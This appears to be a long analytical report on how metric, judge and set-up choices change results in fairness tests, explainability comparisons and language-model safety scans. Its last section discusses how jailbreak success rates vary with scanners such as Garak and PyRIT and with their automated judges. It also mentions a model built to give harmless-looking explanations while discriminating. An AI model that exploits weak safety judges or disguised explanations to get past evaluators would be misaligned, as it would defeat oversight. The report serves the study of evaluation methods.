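An even split between "fair" and "unfair" gives 52%, the highest possible figure, so five of the seven datasets are close to the maximum.

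Some of these conflicts have little to do with fairness. The generalized entropy index measures how unevenly a model's errors fall on individuals, and the coefficient of variation is a rescaled square root of it, so the two always rank models identically. Yet they produced opposite verdicts on five of the seven datasets because the same limit of 0.1 applied to both. On the heart disease data, for example, their typical values were 0.09 and 0.60. Another of the 26 metrics, the overall selection rate, doesn't compare groups. With an "ideal value" of 0, its result was "unfair" on every dataset.

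The published table also contains errors. On the German credit data, it marks the difference in true positive rates as fair and the difference in false negative rates as unfair, although the two differences are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The summary row lists 34% of that dataset's verdicts as "unfair", but the correct figure is 42% (11 of 26). Rechecking the German verdicts against the reported medians changes four of them but leaves the number of "unfair" verdicts at 11.

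To find out which metrics move together, Majumder and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between them across the repeated runs and grouped those that correlated strongly in either direction. The 26 metrics fell into seven clusters:

| What the metrics in the cluster compare | Metrics | Datasets with a majority of "unfair" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| False omission rates and overall error rates | 4 | 2, with one tie |
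| Absolute average odds difference and bias amplification | 2 | 6 |
| Inequality between individuals | 3 | 5 |
| False discovery rates | 2 | 1, with one tie |
| True positive, false positive, false negative and selection rates | 8 | 6 |
| Inequality between groups | 6 | 0 |
| Overall selection rate | 1 | 7 |

The false discovery rate is 1 minus precision, so the fourth cluster tests predictive parity. Most of the fifth cluster tests parts of equalized odds. In the published verdicts, the majorities in these two clusters disagreed on five of the seven datasets.

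The COMPAS results show the trade-off from the theorems in real data. The model predicts which defendants will not reoffend. The false discovery rates of the two groups differed by 0.04, within the limit of 0.1, but their true positive rates differed by 0.27 and their false positive rates by 0.19. The researchers then used reweighing, which reduces bias by changing how much each training example counts. Both error-rate gaps shrank to about 0.01 or less, but the gap in false discovery rates grew to 0.14, so the verdicts on both fairness definitions reversed. On the census data, reweighing moved half of the 26 metrics towards their ideal values and the other half away from them.

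Majumder and colleagues advise developers to decide what kind of fairness matters for the application, find the matching clusters and test one metric from each. If the metrics within a cluster conflict, developers should choose one metric with a "fair" result and one with an "unfair" result. If clusters conflict with each other, a policymaker or domain expert should settle it by deciding which errors do more harm. In cancer screening, for example, a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The researchers also consider it safe to ignore the two inequality clusters, because the values of those metrics hardly changed with the data.

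The advice to test one metric per cluster is risky. The fifth cluster includes measures of both equalized odds and demographic parity, which can conflict. In the shortlisting example, the first model has identical error rates in both groups but a selection-rate ratio of only 0.64. The second has unequal error rates and a ratio of 0.80. A developer who tested only the selection ratio would prefer the second model, although it makes more mistakes about group B and no fewer about group A. Two metrics may correlate in one collection of models but not in another. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may depend on the choice of models, datasets and clustering method.

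Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) give more reason for caution about the datasets in *Bias Begins with Data*. They assembled 44 datasets and tested seven debiasing methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, training 5,440 models, including untreated baselines. The ranking of the methods varied considerably between combinations, and no method was consistently best. They also warn that the census, COMPAS and German credit datasets, three of the seven used in the 2021 study, have problems such as contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. They used only two fairness metrics, so their experiments don't show whether the seven clusters would reappear.

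### The four-fifths rule

The limit of 0.8 comes from American employment guidelines. Federal agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the rate of the group selected most often. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact, which is discrimination that need not be intentional. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) trace how computer scientists turned this guideline into a general test of fairness.

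The main step was a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues that defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less between the selection rates of a minority and the majority. This definition was no longer limited to employment, treated a low ratio as disparate impact itself rather than as evidence of it, and compared the minority with the majority instead of with the group that had the highest selection rate. It also included a ratio of exactly 0.80, so the second shortlisting model, which has that ratio, is acceptable under the guideline but not under the 2015 definition.

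Watkins and colleagues examined seven toolkits and found that all except Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. But they describe a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn and adopted the one in AIF360 instead. Unlike most of the toolkits, Aequitas also applies the threshold to other metrics, such as false positive rates. The documentation for DataRobot, a commercial platform, gives an example in which a company hires 60 of 70 men and 5 of 30 women. It describes the model as unfair to women because the ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.195.

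AIF360's materials contain two versions of the rule. Majumder and colleagues used a range of 0.8 to 1.2, under which the result can depend on which group is in the denominator. A ratio of 0.81 passes, but swapping the groups gives 1.23, which fails. Watkins and colleagues quote a symmetrical version from an AIF360 tutorial that would accept both ratios.

The result also depends on which outcome one counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the second group's rejection rate is 2.5 times the first's (5% against 2%). Delaney and colleagues warn that ratios become unstable when the rates are close to zero, but differences also become uninformative then because they shrink towards zero.

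A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. As Watkins and colleagues describe the law, a claimant first needs statistical evidence of a disparity, measured against a suitable comparison population, and must show that the practice in question caused it. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. The employer can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, and the availability of a less discriminatory alternative may also matter.

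Significance tests and the four-fifths rule can disagree. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.6, which fails the rule, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance 65% of the time. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion.

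### Bias tests for language models

A language model has no single confusion matrix, so tests of its bias vary even more in what they measure. Guey and colleagues compared ten tools and found that they disagreed about which models were most biased. Other recent work has looked at questionnaires designed for people and at translations of the same test.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. Sexism and racism scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47, and concern for fairness had a correlation of −0.37 with hostile sexism. The paper counts these results as convergent validity because they match theoretical expectations, but Campbell and Fiske would class them as correlations between different traits measured by the same method. If the models tend to agree with statements, that could produce some of the same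 pattern, so the results are weak evidence that the questionnaires measure prejudice.

The most direct way to isolate the effect of a test's form is to keep the stereotypes fixed and change only how the test presents them, as *BiAxisBias* (2026) does. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did this with languages, using ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The test had 362 English items, 200 of them from StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a model a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of a sentence. Kumar translated the items into seven languages. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions, its score is

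$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell^+}}{e^{\ell^+} + e^{\ell^-}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language for all ten models. It was 0.528 in Spanish and 0.506 in Hindi. To check whether the drops were noise, Kumar also reworded the English items. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than the effect of rewording, but the drop in Spanish was not.

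The results for individual items don't support the conclusion that the models are less biased in Hindi. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Poor translation explains little of this difference, because the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that a language model judged fully faithful. Unreliable Hindi scores don't explain it either, because rewording an item within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84. In most languages, scores were on average as far from 0.5 as in English, so the models still had preferences, but different ones that partly cancelled out in the average. Kumar can't tell whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether translation changes what an item expresses.

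The rankings of the models changed too. Kumar's published averages give these Spearman correlations between each model's English score and its score in another language:

| Language | Correlation with the English ranking |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.85 |
| French | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.02 |
| Korean | −0.21 |
| Hindi | −0.24 |
| Swahili | −0.41 |

With ten models, only the first two are distinguishable from zero. The English scores ranged only from 0.521 to 0.552, so noise may explain much of the change in ranking. Even so, the English version of this test doesn't predict which of these models would score lowest in Hindi. Kumar advises against using individual models' scores to choose one for deployment.

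Kumar also identified errors that can change the conclusion without triggering a warning. In one release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotyped sentence, but users can easily assume it marks the stereotyped one. In BBQ, another bias benchmark, users can easily assume that the order of the answers shows which one is stereotyped, but it doesn't. When Kumar deliberately made these labelling errors, the English average fell to 0.49, a slight lean against stereotypes, and no other language showed a reliable drop.

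## How often do explainability toolkits disagree on the same model?

Explainability methods often disagree about the same prediction, but the rate depends on the data and on what counts as disagreement. On one news classifier, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On an image classifier, two methods agreed on 95% of the most important regions. Researchers have mostly compared methods, such as SHAP and LIME, rather than the software packages that contain them. Bugs and random noise explain only part of the disagreement, because the methods also measure different things.

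### Three ways to divide up a prediction

SHAP and LIME are both methods of feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a small function to show how methods can conflict:

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

Suppose every input is 1, so the prediction is 6. The baseline sets every input to 0, which gives a prediction of 0.

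SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the feature adds to the output when it is switched from 0 to 1, taken over every order of switching the features. Switching on $x_1$ adds 3 if $x_2$ is already on and nothing if it isn't. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $x_1$ gets 1.5, and so does $x_2$. The other two features always add 1 and 2, so those are their scores.

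A simpler method starts from the full input and removes one feature at a time. Setting $x_1$ to 0 eliminates the product and lowers the prediction from 6 to 3, so the method attributes 3 to $x_1$. It also attributes 3 to $x_2$ for the same reason.

Gradient methods measure how fast the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. At this input, the gradient for $x_1$ is $3x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. Along that line $x_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the average gradient for $x_1$ is 1.5.

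| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Total | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $x_4$ |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $x_4$ |
| Removing one feature | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| Gradient at the input | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |

All four calculations are correct. Removal measures what the prediction would lose without each feature, so it counts the product twice. The Shapley value splits the product between its two features so that the contributions add up to the prediction.

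### The study that named the disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

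The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The table shows the results for the Shapley and removal explanations above. The first four measures use the top three features, and the last two use all four features.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both explanations share | 100% |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 0% |
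| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same direction | 100% |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and direction | 0% |
| Rank correlation | The order of the features (Spearman) | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 67% |

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) work by altering the input. The other four were the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They tested these methods on the COMPAS and German credit tables, news articles and photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models on each table, though gradient methods don't work on trees. They used one neural network for the news and another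 for the photographs. They took enough samples for the explanations to settle, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Only the methods in the second group multiply by the feature's value. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression.

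The methods agreed less on news, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the image. When the features were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

These percentages should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. COMPAS has only seven features, so two random selections of five would overlap by 71% on average and never by less than 60%. A feature agreement of 70% on COMPAS would therefore be no better than chance. The news texts averaged about 44 words, and two random orderings of the words would match in only about 2% of positions, so a rank agreement of 8% would be well above chance.

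A separate survey asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do, but only 14 people answered this question. Seven had personal rules (such as choosing a favourite method), five had no solution, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

### Later findings and the causes of disagreement

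Later studies also found disagreement, with one exception. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave identical results on a linear model, as the mathematics requires. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) tested an ensemble of image networks and found correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 between LIME's maps of important regions and those from another method. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even on whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction.

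Results can also vary within one method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical features into bins and measured how much the explanations changed. With five or more bins, binning changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did. The three highest-ranked features stayed the same throughout.

Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between methods to differences in how the methods handle interactions between features and how they fill in the features they remove. In the worked example, the four methods disagree only because of the interaction term $3x_1x_2$.

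The simplest way to fill in a missing feature is to use a baseline value. Suppose the baseline for $x_2$ is 1 instead of 0, perhaps because 1 is its typical value. Removing $x_2$ then changes nothing, so its Shapley value falls to 0, while that of $x_1$ rises to 3. $x_1$ therefore replaces $x_4$ as the top-ranked feature, although the model and the input are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites work in which replacing a baseline of zero with the average input reversed the sign of most features' attributions under Integrated Gradients.

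Another option is to average over values from the data. The rule for this is part of the value function, which defines the model's "prediction" when only some of the features are known. A marginal value function draws the missing features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional value function draws only values that are plausible given the known ones. The two agree when the features are independent.

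Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the difference by making $x_4$ depend on $x_3$. Let $x_3$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let $x_4$ follow a normal distribution with mean $x_3$ and standard deviation 1. If we know only that $x_4 = 1$, the marginal version gives it a contribution of 2, directly from the formula. But $x_4 = 1$ also makes $x_3 = 1$ more likely, which raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to 0.76. The conditional version adds this 0.76, giving $x_4$ a contribution of 2.76. Someone debugging the model's formula would probably want the marginal value, while someone asking what $x_4$ reveals about the prediction would want the conditional one.

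### A protocol for checking comparability

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative about a model only if the methods made the same choices. They propose a four-step check:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a larger computing budget.
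4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps find no difference that could explain it.

This would rule out many uninteresting conflicts, including Krishna and colleagues' comparisons of plain gradients with KernelSHAP. But the steps don't cover how each method handles interactions. In the worked example, the Shapley value and removal use the same output, features, baseline and value function, and neither has any approximation error. Their disagreement would count as substantive under the protocol, although both are right. A fifth step should compare how the methods divide an interaction. If that is the only remaining difference, the disagreement is useful because it shows that the model contains an interaction.

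### What attribution can't determine

Even comparable methods can fail to answer the user's question. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether a feature affects the prediction at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well some popular methods can answer such questions.

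The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means the features' contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the feature's contribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If model A is $f(x) = x$, and model B rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling, the contribution is 1 in both models. But a slightly higher feature value would raise A's prediction and lower B's, so a reader can't tell from the contribution which way the prediction would move.

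Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Suppose a user relies only on the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

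A coin toss also achieves 1. The proof assumes that the model comes from a rich class of functions, such as neural networks, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attribution works well.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overstates the theorem by describing it as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both. The theorem also doesn't prove that every attribution is useless, because it concerns the worst case. The plain gradient, for example, correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change matters.

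The experiments suggest that ordinary practice is close to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each dataset and checked the explanations by changing features and observing the predictions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing for determining whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, or whether the feature mattered locally. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

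### Different models that make the same prediction

Explanations can also differ because the models differ, which is a separate problem from disagreement between methods on one model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared, in pairs, the SHAP explanations of four tree-based models and a logistic regression trained on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

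Two models can both label a defendant "high risk" while calculating the risk differently, and accurate explanations of them should then differ, so these figures don't show that SHAP is wrong. On COMPAS, one tree-based model relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression relied most on age. Part of the gap may also come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for logistic regression. In a check with LIME on five datasets, the gap was in the same direction but only 0.08 instead of 0.26.

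Retraining the same type of model can also change its explanation. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of the features can then simultaneously reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

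Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of a case, and sending the case to a human reviewer if the average is below 0.5. This could help a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less relevant to a rejected applicant, who needs to know why one model produced the rejection.

### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

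Averaging the Shapley and removal results in the worked example gives 2.25 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 1 for $x_3$ and 2 for $x_4$. These averages sum to 7.5, so they don't divide up the prediction of 6, and they don't give the effect of removing each feature either. Averaging makes more sense when the methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) proves that the error of a combined explanation is no greater than the weighted average of the errors of its parts. If two explanations have errors of 0.1 and 0.5, an equal mix has an error of at most 0.3, which could still be three times the better one's error. The paper improves on equal mixing by choosing weights that optimise measures of explanation quality.

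*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) objects that an average still ranks every feature, however uncertain the ranking is. An alternative is to report only the comparisons that all the explanations agree on. In the worked example, that would place $x_3$ last and leave the order of the other three open. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between interchangeable features, which keeps the rate of reversals below 1%. But the average describes what such models tend to rely on, and the one model a company deploys may be different.

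Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train neural networks to minimise

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors, $D$ measures disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the cost in accuracy was less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

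Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to test whether the explainers were agreeing on meaningless answers. On the electricity data, random features appeared among LIME's top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, so the explanations had not become less sensible by this test.

The training also made the networks closer to linear. In the worked example, replacing $3x_1x_2$ with the linear terms $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ makes all four methods agree and leaves the prediction at 6, but it changes the prediction from 0 to 1.5 when $x_1$ is 1 and the other inputs are 0. The explanations agree because the model has changed, which is acceptable only if the new model is good enough at its task. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't claim that consensus by itself makes a model more interpretable.

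### Agreement, faithfulness and release gates

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of this, because the methods may all miss the same thing. In the one-feature example, completeness requires both SHAP and Integrated Gradients to give a contribution of 1 whether the model is rising or falling, so their perfect agreement is a method effect. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is better evidence, though *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign of robustness, not as proof.

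Explainers can correctly agree on a flaw that should block a model's release. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which concerns models that detect poultry disease from sound, warns that explainers may agree strongly that a prediction depends on background noise. If the model does use the noise, the explanation is faithful, but the model is unsafe to rely on.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria for measuring faithfulness directly can rank the same explanations differently. In the worked example, a criterion would favour the method built on the same idea. Removing one feature at a time would favour the removal method, and checking whether the contributions add up to the prediction would favour the Shapley value.

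When deciding whether to release a model, it is more useful to treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a lender forbids the use of postcodes, and LIME ranks postcode among the top five features but SHAP doesn't. The lender can change only the postcode in many applications and count how many decisions change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates a similar process with an AI agent that checks claims drawn from explanation tools and labels each one supported, contradicted or unresolved.

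The gate would then depend on the share of decisions that changed, which has a clear meaning and can have a threshold. But the test would miss a model that infers the postcode from other features.

Explanations can help a lender decide which features to test first, and a warning from one method is enough to justify testing a feature. But a contribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a discriminatory model produces harmless-looking explanations under both LIME and SHAP. A lender should therefore test postcode directly even if every explainer ranks it last.

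## How much does a language model's safety result depend on the scanner, the judge and the test set-up?

In a 2024 comparison, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4o 8% of the time with one scanner and 55% with another. Gaps of this size come from the attack prompts, the judge that decides which attacks worked, and the software around the model. Changing only the judge can reverse most of the verdicts in a category of attacks. Building the model into an agent usually changes the average safety score less, but on one benchmark it moved individual models' scores by more than 15 points in opposite directions.

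### The attack success rate as a function of model and judge

Suppose a scanner sends $N$ attack prompts $x_i$ to a model $M$, and a judge $J$ marks each reply 1 if it counts the attack as successful and 0 if it doesn't. The ASR is the average mark:

$$\text{ASR}(M, J) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) include the judge in the formula for attack success rate (ASR) because scanner users often treat the ASR as a property of the model alone.

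Let $\alpha$ be the share of attacks that really succeed, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. The expected result is

$$\text{ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

A reported attack success rate (ASR) depends on the share of real successes the judge catches, $t$, and the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes, $f$. If 10% of attacks really succeed, a judge with $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$ gives an ASR of 13.5%, while a judge with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.30$ gives 36.5% for the same replies. If $t$ and $f$ are known, the true success rate is $\alpha = (\text{ASR} - f)/(t - f)$, but both can change with the model and the attack. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes on two models, but wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks on model X and 20% on model Y. If the true success rates are 20% for X and 10%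 for Y, the reported ASRs are 22% and 27%, so Y appears less safe than X even though fewer attacks on it succeed.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the standard it approximates, such as a company's policy on harmful content. They argue that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if both are valid estimates of comparable quantities. Comparing mismatched ASRs is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

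The number of attempts per prompt can create such a mismatch. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, its errors are independent, and the model never gives a harmful reply. A tester who makes one attempt per prompt will report an ASR of about 1%. A tester who makes 100 attempts and counts a prompt as broken if the judge marks any of them as a success will report about 63%, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

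### Changing the judge in Garak

In Nvidia's scanner Garak, 82% of the built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as looking for phrases that signal a refusal. Erez and colleagues ran 25 of Garak's attack categories on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They ran each scan three times at temperature 0 and collected about 23,000 replies. They had another language model, Grok 4.1, judge the same replies using a general description of a successful attack.

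Garak's default judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in Continuation to 97% in Misleading, which tests whether a model supports false claims.

These disagreement rates are upper limits on the difference in attack success rate (ASR), because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Erez and colleagues conclude that the judge largely determines the ASR in the six worst categories, but this doesn't follow from the disagreement rate alone.

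To estimate which judge was better, they had GPT-5.2 mark the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier marks. The table shows how often each judge agreed with this verifier in five of the categories and on average:

| Attack category | Garak's default judge | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
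| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The first three rows account for about 60% of Grok's overall advantage. A judge that is wrong 98% of the time on a yes/no question has probably either reversed the meaning of success or given nearly every reply the same mark, so fixing a few rules might achieve much of the improvement without a language model. Garak's default judges also did better than Grok in four categories. One of these was leak replay, which checks whether a model repeats text from its training data, and string matching is a sensible way to check that.

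Replacing the default judge in 17 categories gave 89.9% agreement, slightly more than replacing it in every category (89.3%). But Erez and colleagues chose the 17 categories using the same replies on which they measured the improvement, so this small advantage may not hold for other replies. Replacing every judge added \$5.25 to the cost of a scan.

They also give each ASR an uncertainty range equal to Grok's rate of disagreement with the verifier. They report ranges of up to ±33 points, but Grok's 59.5% agreement in the Topic category would imply about ±40. Each range shows how far apart the two judges' ASRs could be if every disagreement went the same way, so it isn't a confidence interval, and the actual difference is often smaller.

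The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which can itself be wrong. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. Overall agreement was good, but the sample averages only eight replies per category, and 10 of the 14 disagreements came from three categories. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also misclassify replies in similar ways, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate. Such errors hardly matter for the Misleading category, where the gap between the judges exceeds 90 points. They could change which judge ranks higher in the Encoding category, where Grok scored 73.7% and the default judge 71.7%, and where GPT-5.2 made more errors than in any other category.

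### Four scanners on the same four models

Some of the same researchers had earlier compared whole scanners. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran Garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models, with about 5,000 attack prompts in total. They sorted the attacks into broad groups to make the scanners comparable. The ASRs for jailbreaks were:

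| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

If a company accepted an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 20%, GPT-4o would pass with Giskard and PyRIT and fail with the other two scanners. The scanners agree somewhat better on the order of the models. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is 0.58 for the four scanners. Unrelated rankings of four models would average 0.25, but they would reach at least 0.58 about 7% of the time.

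Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to estimate the judges' errors. In the worst case, Garak's judges misclassified 37% of the attacks. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable on average than the rules in Garak and CyberSecEval. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to produce unethical content, and another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. Language-model judges made different mistakes. For example, one flagged harmful information in a reply but marked the attack as failed because the reply also contained a refusal.

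Judge error can't explain the whole gap between Garak and Giskard on GPT-4o. Their attack success rates differ by at least 27 points even after allowing for estimated margins of error of about 17 points for Garak and 3 for Giskard. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the attacks, since the scanners use different prompts under the same heading. All four scanners have changed since 2024, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing one now.

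### How well judges agree with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four published safety judges were on average only slightly better than chance, which seems hard to reconcile with the 93% agreement between GPT-5.2 and a human. The study collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For example, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised harmful requests, and 58% of a larger Gemma model's replies.

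Part of the contrast arises because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 are clear refusals and 100 look suspicious, but only 50 of the suspicious ones are harmful. A judge that counts all 100 as successful attacks is right about 95% of all replies but only 50% of the suspicious ones. Despite its high overall accuracy, its ASR is 10%, double the true rate of 5%.

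The human labels count a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that requires usable information would score lower against these labels because it applies a different standard.

The study corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after this correction. That attack makes many attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply. The correction can only lower an ASR, because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed.

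Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. The four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and one judge's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on replies that the other three all misjudged. This matters for any release rule that pools judges, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

### Noise from prompts and software

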